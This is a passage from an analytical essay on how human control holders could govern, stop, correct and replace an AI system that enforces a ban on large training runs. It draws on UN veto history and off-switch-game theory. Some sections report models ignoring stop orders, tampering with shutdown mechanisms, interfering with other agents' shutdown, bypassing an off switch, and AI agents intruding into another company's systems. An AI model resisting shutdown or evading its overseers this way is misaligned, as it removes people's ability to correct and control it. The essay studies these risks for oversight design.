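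Others may want to destroy the enforcer. In *The Shattered Leviathan*, the newsletter writer codeoncode criticises Bullock and colleagues for assuming that threats come from people who want power or security. One of the essay's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. At its height, it had more than 10,000 members and over $1 billion in assets. Punishment is unlikely to deter such people, and capable ones might get posts in an oversight body. codeoncode suggests vetting the beliefs of everyone involved in oversight but concedes that this could lead to a single compulsory political outlook. Vetting could also make the holders of authority less independent of one another, since people selected for similar opinions tend to make similar mistakes.

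High thresholds help saboteurs, as do easy stops. A holder can destroy his key or refuse to use it, and when an order needs k of n keys, n − k + 1 refusals block it. With seven holders, blocking an order takes four holders at a threshold of four, two at a threshold of six, and one if all seven must agree.

One compromise is to require more holders for a broad stop than for a narrow one. Two holders might be able to halt an airstrike or any other irreversible sanction, while suspending all enforcement might take four. Detection could continue in either case. A time limit on broad stops would be a weak safeguard by itself, because a site with 100,000 chips could complete a dozen banned six-hour runs during a three-day suspension. The automatic holds at large sites should therefore be among the hardest things for a small group to switch off.

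Amendments can have the highest threshold because they can usually wait. If each of seven holders has a 20% chance of being unavailable on a given day, a one-day vote that requires six of them fails 42% of the time because too few are available. If keeping the vote open for a month cuts each holder's chance of being unavailable to 2%, the vote fails for this reason only 0.8% of the time. An irreversible sanction can also wait, and so can have the same threshold, if a hold has already stopped the suspected run.

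The highest threshold should also apply to changes in the list of holders. If four of the seven could replace the other three, anyone who controlled four holders would soon control all seven.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over nearly the same problem. On 14 June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, and would inspect and license the rest. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, which would have made it harder for one country to seize them all. Baruch also wanted penalties for seizing a plant or wilfully obstructing the authority, so his plan addressed attacks on the enforcer as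 well as secret bombs.

The UN Charter allowed any of the five great powers to block a punishment. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic weapons: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left too little time for extended discussion. His argument would be even stronger if the violation were a six-hour training run.

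Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks within three months. He also insisted that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. In the record of the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko agreed that violators should be punished, but only by a decision that all five great powers accepted. Giving up that rule, he said, would mean assuming from the start that the great powers might be the violators. This was a poor objection, because they were the countries most able to build a bomb. An unidentified speaker in a United Nations record of the debate made the stronger argument, replying that the punishment of a violator could not depend on the will of one permanent member.

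Gromyko had a stronger case when he complained that the plan favoured the United States. The authority would have decided by majority vote, and Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, says the majority clearly belonged to the Americans. The vote on 30 December supports this. Ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report containing the ban on vetoes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Command would formally have been divided among many countries, but if they usually voted together, the Soviet Union had reason to see them as a single control holder.

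The two sides agreed that inspection and punishment could have different voting thresholds. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) quotes Gromyko as accepting that the inspectors should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". President Truman wrote in February 1947 that the General Assembly had unanimously endorsed inspection without any veto over its operations, but that the problem of enforcement remained (Truman Library, 1947). The agreement never produced an inspectorate, and the whole plan was dead by early 1947.

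The veto alone doesn't explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* points to a quarrel over timing, in which the Americans wanted international control before they reduced their stockpile and the Soviets wanted the bomb banned first. According to UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A different voting rule might not have changed their minds.

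Abolishing the veto might also have achieved little, since punishing the Soviet Union against its will could have meant war under any voting rule. An AI leviathan would be strong enough to carry out the majority's decision. Baruch's rule would therefore be more useful than it would have been in 1946, and great powers would have more reason to refuse it.

### The Security Council veto

The veto that Baruch wanted to limit still exists. A substantive Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block it by voting against it. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the founders wanted to improve on the League of Nations, whose unanimity rule had led to gridlock. They restricted the veto to the great powers, which would not have joined without it. The veto also let those powers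 block enforcement that might involve their own armed forces.

By the end of 2025, the Security Council's five permanent members had used the veto 320 times, on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of these vetoes, and the United States cast 94. Some vetoes protected friendly governments from punishment. Between 1974 and 1981, for example, Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts about South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. The Council could still act when the five agreed or abstained, and in 1977 it imposed an arms embargo on South Africa, one of only two sanctions regimes it authorised during the Cold War.

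Agreement is hard when any one permanent member can block a proposal. If each of the five independently objected to a fifth of all proposals (an invented figure), 67% would fail. Links between members make deadlock less common but capture easier. If two members always voted alike, 59% of proposals would fail, but whoever controlled one of the two would control both.

When a council deadlocks, measures that need renewal lapse and the others stay in force. In March 2024, thirteen members of the UN Security Council voted to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, but China abstained and Russia vetoed the extension. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the monitoring would end but the sanctions would remain in force. The experts needed a new mandate every year, whereas the sanctions had no expiry date. Russia had apparently proposed a clause that would have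 made the Council renew the sanctions annually too, according to Security Council Report (2024). If the Council had accepted it, Russia could later have ended the sanctions by vetoing their renewal.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed a veto to restore UN sanctions rather than block them. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. Russia and China deny that it was valid, but NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) treats the sanctions as in force. An enforcer could have a similar rule, under which an automatic hold continues unless a majority votes to lift it. The drawback is that a few holders could keep an innocent site closed.

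Snapback did not protect the monitoring. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the mandate for the panel of experts on Iran, although eleven Council members supported it. Even under its existing mandate, the panel had no members. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the two countries had rejected eight candidates in April. The sanctions committee also had no chair, because Council members couldn't agree on one. A threshold for stopping the enforcer is therefore easy to evade if a smaller group can block its budget or the appointment of its inspectors.

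Some of the lost monitoring may be replaceable. NDTV mentions a possible team that includes the United States, Britain, France and Germany, like the one that replaced the North Korean panel. Willing states can monitor a suspect without the Council's permission, though the suspect's allies have less reason to believe what those states report.

An expiry date can also produce a result that neither side proposed. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two votes on the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there. Russia vetoed the American draft, which would have ended the mission in April 2027. Russia's draft, which would have extended the mission until October 2027, got only three votes. The mandate therefore ran out the next day, 31 October 2026, although both drafts would have continued the mission for at least six months. A time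 limit on an enforcer's powers carries the same risk. One remedy is a short automatic extension on the existing terms while the control holders negotiate.

Publicity has been a weak check on the veto. Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that it did so after the Iran vote. Permanent members don't have to explain their vetoes at these meetings, but through the end of 2025 every member that had cast one chose to speak. The permanent members still vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The debates may have prevented some vetoes, but they have not made them rare.

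Each permanent member can also keep its veto indefinitely, even though the distribution of power has changed greatly since 1945. A change to the Charter needs the support of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. The founders of an AI enforcer might have to offer similar privileges to get great powers to join. They should at least make those privileges expire, because later holders will have little reason to give them up.

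### The internet's root signing key

The internet's root signing key is protected by a threshold rule among individuals. Software that looks up an internet address can check that nobody has altered the answer by following a chain of digital signatures that leads back to this key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from the technical community, known as crypto officers, and at least three of them normally take part before a device can sign anything. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that unlocks the backup, and restoring the backup takes five of them.

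These thresholds suit the two jobs. With the invented probabilities used earlier, three out of seven gives a capture risk of 0.4% and a deadlock risk of 0.5%, which is reasonable for a routine task that must happen every few months. Five out of seven makes capture much less likely but raises the deadlock risk to 15%. That is tolerable for a backup that people may never need and could probably take some time to restore.

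The volunteers keep the keys to safe deposit boxes inside ICANN's buildings, but they need ICANN's staff to let them in and open the safes. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed a signing ceremony by several days, even though the volunteers were ready. Two months later, the pandemic made travel difficult, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. The formal threshold hadn't changed, but for that ceremony a single organisation had both the building and the keys. An enforcer's control holders would face similar pressure in an emergency, when their independence matters most.

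Neither problem interrupted the service, because ICANN prepares signatures months ahead. At the ceremony during the pandemic, it prepared nine months' worth instead of the usual three. For an enforcer's detection work, holders could likewise approve several months of monitoring at a time and renew it well before it runs out, but stockpiling approvals for airstrikes would be reckless.

The root key is a much easier case than an AI that enforces rules. If the key's holders misused it, network operators could stop trusting it and install another, but states could not remove an AI leviathan so easily.

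## Keeping the power to stop, correct and replace it

If network operators stopped trusting the root key, they could install another and keep using the internet. Those who control an AI enforcer need similar freedom, which requires separate powers to halt it, change its mandate, and replace it without a gap in enforcement.

Halting the AI is the fastest remedy, because somebody can cut the power or revoke a key in seconds, but it leaves the ban without an enforcer. Changing the mandate keeps enforcement going, and it is the right remedy if the fault lies in the rule, such as a definition of AI that covers spellcheckers. If the fault is a detector that misreads power records, the system needs to be replaced, which takes longest because somebody has to build and test a new one.

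Control holders who can only halt the enforcer are in a weak position. Suppose it wrongly closes ten data centres a day, but switching it off would let a rival state finish a banned training run. The control holders will probably leave it on, and anyone who profits from the fault can count on that. A tested successor makes their threat to switch it off believable, because the successor can take over enforcement.

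The simplest way to avoid a gap is to let the old and new systems overlap. For some months, the new enforcer could watch the same sites without any authority to act, while reviewers compare its alarms with the old one's. The holders would then transfer the authority to impose sanctions from the old system to the new one. If both could order holds during the overlap, and each raised ten false alarms a day, up to twenty innocent sites a day would lose power. The old system must also be fit to run for those months. If it isn't, people will have to enforce the rules themselves for a while.

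### Why a right to stop it is not enough

The powers to stop, correct and replace an AI enforcer work only if their holders notice the fault, the AI complies, and society can manage without it. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about 73% of the time.

An operator can take much longer to notice that its AI is doing harm than to stop it. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had every right to stop the agents, but it found that they were probably its own only on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its own part in it, so owners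 of sites that an AI enforcer has sanctioned should be able to directly contact the people who can halt it.

A government may notice the danger and still be unable to act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not find the machines it was running on. Backup generators might also keep it running, as on-site power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. If the company wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

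An enforcer should be easier to stop than a runaway commercial system, because its builders know where it runs and can give the holders control of every switch, including those for the generators. But the builders also have to protect it from hostile states, and the duplicate sites and backup power that help it survive an attack make it harder for the holders to turn off.

Stopping an AI system takes both legal authority and technical means, and one can exist without the other. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study by the legal scholar Oren Perez, who found no usable way to stop the system in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, not technical. The European Union has the opposite problem. It has been able to order an AI model withdrawn from its market since August 2026, but a month later OpenAI told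 members of Congress that it was still building an automated shutdown capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*).

The obvious way to test whether a stop works is to try it. In September 2026, California's governor signed an executive order calling for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with continuing independent checks that they work. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then verifies that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The drills would also cover agents that work as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

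A drill for an enforcer should also test whether inspectors can cope without it. Each extra job the enforcer takes on makes that less likely. If it also protects hospitals and power grids from hackers, the people with the power to stop it can't halt a faulty detector without exposing the hospitals, unless its builders have kept enforcement and protection in separate systems.

### The off-switch game

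Whether the enforcer obeys a stop order depends partly on its goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that AIs meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they have to give something up to do so. An enforcer that prevented the pressing would escape control, and one that caused it would leave violators unchecked.

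An AI can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the machine is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proposes making the AI uncertain about what people want. It models an AI that is considering an action worth U to a human. The AI doesn't know whether U is positive or negative, and it aims to get the human as much value as possible.

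| The AI's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the AI off when U is negative. By waiting for the human's decision, the AI therefore gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than acting at once, and it is better on average if the AI thinks U could be positive or negative.

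*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so the expected value of asking is 18.

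In general, let G be the AI's estimate of the good that the action might do (its probability times its average size), and let L be the same estimate for the harm. Acting is worth G − L, waiting is worth G, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting therefore beats the better of the other two options by the smaller of G and L. In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so waiting is worth 8 more than booking at once.

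An AI that is certain its action can do no harm puts L at 0, so it gains nothing from waiting for the human. It will still wait if the human is perfectly rational, because it loses nothing by waiting, but any chance of a wrong answer makes acting alone the better choice.

Human error weakens the result even when the AI is uncertain. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Waiting is then worth (1 − e)G − eL, which beats acting at once only if e is less than L/(G + L). The hotel assistant would still wait at error rates of up to 31%. In Neth's second example, the assistant is 90% sure that its owner wants the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. G is now 40.5 and L only 0.5, so the assistant stops waiting for her answer once her error rate passes about 1.2%.

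In the earlier example, an enforcer checked 10,000 sites a day and human reviewers were wrong 10% of the time. An enforcer as doubtful as the first assistant would wait for those reviewers, while one as confident as the second would go ahead without them. Going ahead might be the better decision if its confidence was justified. But the holders need the switch most when the enforcer is confident and wrong, and its calculation looks the same whether or not its confidence is justified.

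Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised much of this. They wouldn't want a self-driving car to let a toddler travelling alone to preschool switch it off. They also found that an AI that is overconfident about the value of its actions is hard to correct, but one with too little confidence is ineffective, and the loss of effectiveness grows when it has more actions to choose from. An enforcer that doubted whether anybody wanted the ban enforced would refer every case to its reviewers, bringing back the delays that automation was supposed to remove.

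### Later replies to the off-switch game

Much of the later work relaxes one assumption at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and proves that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the AI leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds options for the AI to block or cause its own shutdown.

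The most troubling result for an AI enforcer concerns private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a human who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which one its code is for. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on the new system without crashing it, for a payoff of −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

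If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve whenever she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, then, the AI bypasses its off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goal.

The AI can safely leave every decision to a rational human who knows everything it knows or can be told everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues show that only partly closing the gap, by giving the human more information or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often. An enforcer that reads millions of chip logs will always know things its holders don't. They could demand the complete evidence in every case, but they couldn't read it all, and a summary would still leave them knowing less than the AI.

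Neth adds that waiting for the human's answer is different from learning it, because an AI that learns the answer can still ignore it and may expect to do better that way. An AI might even choose not to learn the answer if it gives special weight to the worst case or doubts its own ability to update its beliefs correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed that if the AI has another way to learn what people want, it may disable the switch, find out that way, and then decide for itself.

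Some disobedience might even be useful. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell found that when people aren't perfectly rational, an AI with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by acting on those preferences than by following orders. This argument is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose owner can replace it if it performs badly, but much weaker for an enforcer. The holders can't easily check how well an enforcer models their preferences, and one mistaken refusal to stop could be permanent.

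Neth's strongest objection is that if people make mistakes, designers must give the AI the right initial beliefs about human preferences. That is probably as hard as specifying those preferences correctly, which the game was meant to make unnecessary. The game still explains why an AI might accept a stop order without being forced. But nobody has shown how to build an enforcer that reasons this way, and nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to it.

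### What current models do when told to stop

Most current models usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models in three software-engineering settings. Taken together, the models failed to follow 0.8% to 3.6% of stop orders, depending on the setting. The worst single result was a failure rate of 11.7%. The two most reliable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, failed at most 0.3% of the time in any setting, but no model complied in every case. Some models carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine, and gave unfinished work as the reason.

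Those results come from tests in which the models could verify who had sent the order. When they couldn't, most complied less often. The models most willing to obey real orders also tended to obey forged ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 forgeries. A forged stop order would help a violator, and ignoring a real one would endanger the holders, so the digital signatures that authorise sanctions should cover stop orders too.

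Even a low failure rate matters when an enforcer consists of many agents. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop order, an average of three would keep working, and the chance that all of them stopped would be only 5%. The holders therefore shouldn't rely on the agents' cooperation. They need to be able to withdraw the keys, network connections and power that the agents depend on.

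An AI that complies with an order might also try to prevent the order from being given. Biyani and colleagues did not test for this, and they note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. They cite earlier work by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. According to Financial Express, Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Both rates come from controlled experiments and may not hold in real systems, but a designer who plans to have one AI switch off another should take the higher rate seriously.

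### When people cannot judge the enforcer

Even if an enforcer obeys perfectly, the people who control it must be able to tell when to stop it, and they may not be able to if it is far more capable than they are. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an arrangement very similar to a bounded leviathan, in which a superintelligent system has a limited job, such as verifying compliance with a treaty, and human institutions can override it and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he identifies would remain even if its builders had avoided the worst failures of control.

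Rost judges the arrangement on six dimensions:

- legitimacy, or whether citizens could accept the reasons for its authority;
- accountability, or whether an outside body can see what it does, demand explanations and impose consequences;
- corrigibility, or whether people can correct it and shut it down;
- non-domination, or whether the people it governs can contest its decisions effectively;
- subsidiarity, or whether it handles only what lower levels of government can't;
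- resilience, or whether everything else keeps working if it fails.

He finds that the system would fall short on four of them however it was implemented: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Better institutions might fix the last two. For instance, courts could enforce the limits of the system's mandate, and several AI systems could check one another. Subsidiarity would still be under constant pressure, because legislatures that saw the system succeed at one job would be tempted to give it others, and in a crisis they would probably approve, after the fact, whatever it had done without permission.

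His most useful claim is that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, look at the inflation figures and appoint somebody else. These checks all depend on legislators being able to judge the bank's work. If the gap in ability is extreme, overseers can't follow the system's explanations, evaluate its performance or contest its decisions, so legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail for the same reason. The problem is similar to seven control holders using devices from one supplier, except that here the shared weakness is the holders' limited understanding.

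Rost thinks two of the problems need new political theory and can't be solved by better institutional design. One comes from the philosopher John Rawls's requirement that governments justify their power with reasons citizens can understand. Better tools may eventually reveal what goes on inside an AI, but that won't help if no human could understand its reasoning. The other comes from Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if he never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, but reform can't close the gap in ability between humans and the AI.

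The first of these problems is less severe for an enforcer with a narrow mandate. It might find a hidden data centre by reasoning that nobody can follow, but once it has identified the building, an inspector can go in and count the chips. Any citizen can then understand the justification for the sanction. Rost himself suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge the results.

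The sites the enforcer leaves out are harder for inspectors to check. If an enforcer watching 20,000 sites overlooked five guilty ones, inspectors who visited 200 randomly chosen sites it had cleared would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Finding such omissions takes other sources of information, such as whistleblowers and rival intelligence services.

The problem of domination is harder to avoid, because an AI leviathan is by definition stronger than everyone it governs. Rost attributes the problem to superior intelligence, but that seems wrong for an obedient enforcer. A fairly stupid machine with enough weapons would give its control holders the same uncontrolled power over everyone else. The domination would then come from people, and political theorists have written a good deal about how to restrain people. But they offer no remedy for those outside the group of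 holders, who have nothing to resist the machine with.

Rost may also be too hopeful about corrigibility, without which the other five dimensions hardly matter. He counts its absence among the failures that technical progress could remove, although he finds that each known route to it is either unsolved or contradicts the assumption that the system is superintelligent. He also mentions that a capable system might accept correction because its own reasoning favoured it, but holders who relied on this would be trusting reasoning they couldn't check.

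Critics might object that the result is circular, since a framework drawn from democratic theory was bound to reject a ruler whom citizens can't understand. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, largely meet its standard for accountability. But that shows only that human institutions can pass. His better reply is that the failure reveals an assumption political theory never had to state, because rulers and ruled have always had roughly similar minds. The verdict is also less damning than it sounds, because Rost treats failure on any one of six dimensions as enough to make a proposal inadequate, but concedes that existing institutions don't fully meet all six.

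### Expiry dates, renewal votes and a human standby

The enforcer's powers can be set to expire unless somebody renews them, which guards against lock-in even if the holders don't notice a fault. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitution and not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days.

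Rost argues that the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage was limited, his society expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he hadn't. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to persist, as they often did in the twentieth century. An AI leviathan would meet none of these conditions by default. Its expiry date therefore has to be built into the system, for example through signing keys that stop working on a set day. A treaty clause would work only if the enforcer, or whoever commanded it, chose to obey.

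The table compares four arrangements. In the two with votes, five of seven control holders must agree to the action that needs a vote.

| Arrangement | Protection against lock-in | Opening for violators who wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date, after which states must negotiate a new enforcer | Strong, since even an unnoticed mistake ends | A known date after which nobody enforces the ban |
| Renewal vote, without which the powers lapse | Strong, since any three holders can end them | Three refusals on a known date |
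| Regular vote on ending the powers, which otherwise continue | Weak, since any three holders can preserve them | Very small |
| Standby human enforcement body | Indirect, since the holders can afford to stop the enforcer | Weaker enforcement during each handover |

A fixed expiry date is the easiest for a violator to exploit. A company with 100,000 registered chips could prepare legally, start training when the enforcer's powers expired, and pass 10²⁴ FLOP within six hours. The next enforcer could punish the company, but the punishment might come too late to matter. A larger run might not fit into one gap between enforcers, but the company could save a partly trained model and finish training it in the next.

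Renewal votes avoid a guaranteed gap in enforcement, but a failed vote could still cause one by accident. If each vote has a 5% chance of failing, an enforcer that needs renewal every year will last 20 years on average. With a vote every ten years, it will last 200. But if a fault appears at a random moment, the next vote would be five years away on average instead of six months. Convergence Analysis wants an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. If every lapse led to disaster, yearly votes could fail at most 0.1% of the time for the expected time to reach a thousand years.

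A standby body could make a lapse much less dangerous. It would be a human agency with its own inspectors, its own copy of the chip register, and access to the power switches. But it would deter poorly on its own. If it stopped 60% of breaches, cheating would be worth 34 on average to the state in the earlier example, while complying would be worth 1. So a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to wait for a handover, or to provoke one by making the enforcer look faulty.

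The standby body could remove most of that opening by having inspectors power down every large cluster for the length of the handover, except those doing essential work such as running hospitals. It would not need to judge other cases individually. The fastest breaches need large sites, and there may be only some hundreds or a little over a thousand data centres above 10 megawatts. The shutdown would be very expensive, and small hidden sites could still operate. But a site with 1,000 chips needs about three weeks to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could not start and finish such a run during a shorter handover.

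Chip licences could produce the same result automatically. If large clusters needed a fresh licence every month, and the licences lapsed along with the enforcer's powers, a failed renewal vote would shut down the chips instead of lifting the ban, so violators would gain nothing by waiting for one. But any three holders could then threaten to shut down most of the world's advanced computing and demand a lot in return for their votes.

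Different powers can also expire at different times. The power to order airstrikes might need renewal every year, automatic holds on suspected runs every five years, and detection every ten. An accidental lapse would then usually remove the power to order airstrikes, which is the most dangerous if misused and the least urgent when used properly. The automatic holds, which are the main protection against a fast breach, could lapse through a failed vote only once every five years.

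A standby body that never enforces anything will soon be unable to, because its staff will lose their skills and the legislature will cut its budget. It could keep in practice by handling a random 5% of the enforcer's alarms from start to finish. At eleven alarms a day, that would be about 200 cases a year. Its inspectors would gather their own evidence in those cases, so the control holders could notice faults without relying on the enforcer's reports.

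## Judging whether a bounded enforcer is better than the alternatives

Even with a standby body and powers that expire, a bounded enforcer is worth building only if it would probably do better than the alternatives. In its 2024 essay, Convergence Analysis concluded that an AI leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a leviathan.

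### Correcting the essay's test

This test is flawed because it compares a chance of failure, p, with a chance of success, m. An enforcer that is perfect except for the risk of bad goals succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice if 1 − p is greater than m, or equivalently if p is less than 1 − m. Suppose p is 0.3 and m is 0.2. By the essay's test, nobody should build the enforcer, yet the chance of success is 70% with it and 20% without it. The test can also wrongly support building one. If p is 0.6 and m is 0.7, the enforcer passes the test but would cut the chance of success from 70% to 40%.

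The corrected comparison assumes that a failed moratorium is as bad as a leviathan with bad goals. It may be less bad, because the AI that somebody builds after the moratorium fails might be safe. If q is the chance that a failed moratorium ends in disaster, the enforcer is worth building only if p is less than (1 − m)q. With m at 0.2 and q at 0.25, that limit is 0.2, the same limit that the essay's test gives. This match is a coincidence, because the two tests agree only when q equals m/(1 − m), and there is no reason why a moratorium that is more likely to succeed should also be more likely to end in disaster if it fails.

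Estimates of q vary widely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe under full-speed development, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also reports results for 25%. If m is 0.2, an enforcer with up to a 60% chance of bad goals would be justified when q is 75%, but only up to 20% when q is 25%.

The values of p and q are also related, since both depend on how well people can control advanced AI. If the enforcer's builders were no better at this than anyone else, p would equal q and the enforcer would never be worth building, because building it would guarantee taking a risk that the moratorium might avoid. Its advocates must therefore show either that a careful project would be much safer than a race, or that a race would be disastrous for other reasons, such as war.

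The test also makes the enforcer look better than it is if m is low for political reasons. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the great powers agree to a moratorium, and an 80% chance that human inspectors can then make it work, so m is 20%. An AI leviathan that needed the same agreement, and had a 30% chance of bad goals, would have only a 17.5% chance of success. It would do better than the inspectors only if states agreed to it more readily, or if somebody built it without their agreement and risked provoking a war.

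### Comparing bounded and unbounded enforcers

A fuller model includes capture and imperfect enforcement:

success = (1 − chance of bad goals) × (1 − chance of capture) × effectiveness

Suppose, with invented values, that an unbounded enforcer has a 30% chance of bad goals, no chance of capture and 95% effectiveness. Its chance of success is 0.70 × 1 × 0.95, or 66.5%. Human control halves the chance of bad goals to 15%, because people can correct some faults, but it adds a 10% chance of capture and lowers effectiveness to 80%. The bounded enforcer's chance of success is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 61.2%. Its designers would have to cut the chance of capture to about 2% to match the unbounded enforcer.

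The difference between the two is small enough for modest changes in the assumptions to reverse it.

| Assumption | Unbounded | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 66.5% | 61.2% |
| Somebody has an 8% chance of capturing the unbounded enforcer while building it | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Violators make ten serious attempts instead of one | 42% | 8% |
| Nobody attempts a breach | 70% | 76.5% |
| People repair half of the bounded enforcer's failures | 66.5% | 81% |
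| The chance of capture applies afresh in every decade of a century | 66.5% | 24% |

Zero is too low an estimate of the unbounded enforcer's chance of capture. Nobody can give it orders once it is running, but its builders choose its goals and could secretly make it loyal to themselves. An 8% chance of this is enough to eliminate its lead.

In the starting values, effectiveness is also the chance of stopping a single decisive breach. With ten independent attempts, even the unbounded enforcer would probably miss at least one. But if both designs deter everyone, effectiveness no longer matters and the bounded one is better. In the earlier deterrence example, an enforcer had to stop 90% of breaches, which only the unbounded one does. Raising the penalty for a stopped breach from 10 to 24 would make 80% enough. An enforcer under human control can therefore deter breaches more easily when the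 penalties are severe or the prize is small.

The strongest reason to prefer the bounded design is that people may be able to repair it. If they repair one in seven of its failures and none of the unbounded enforcer's, the bounded design is better. But some failures are much harder to repair than others. Someone who had captured the enforcer would resist, and nobody may be able to undo a breach that produced a superintelligence. If missed breaches can never be undone, people must repair about 23% of the other failures for the bounded design to be better. Designers also have to avoid counting the same repairs twice, since the 15% chance of bad goals already accounts for people correcting some faults.

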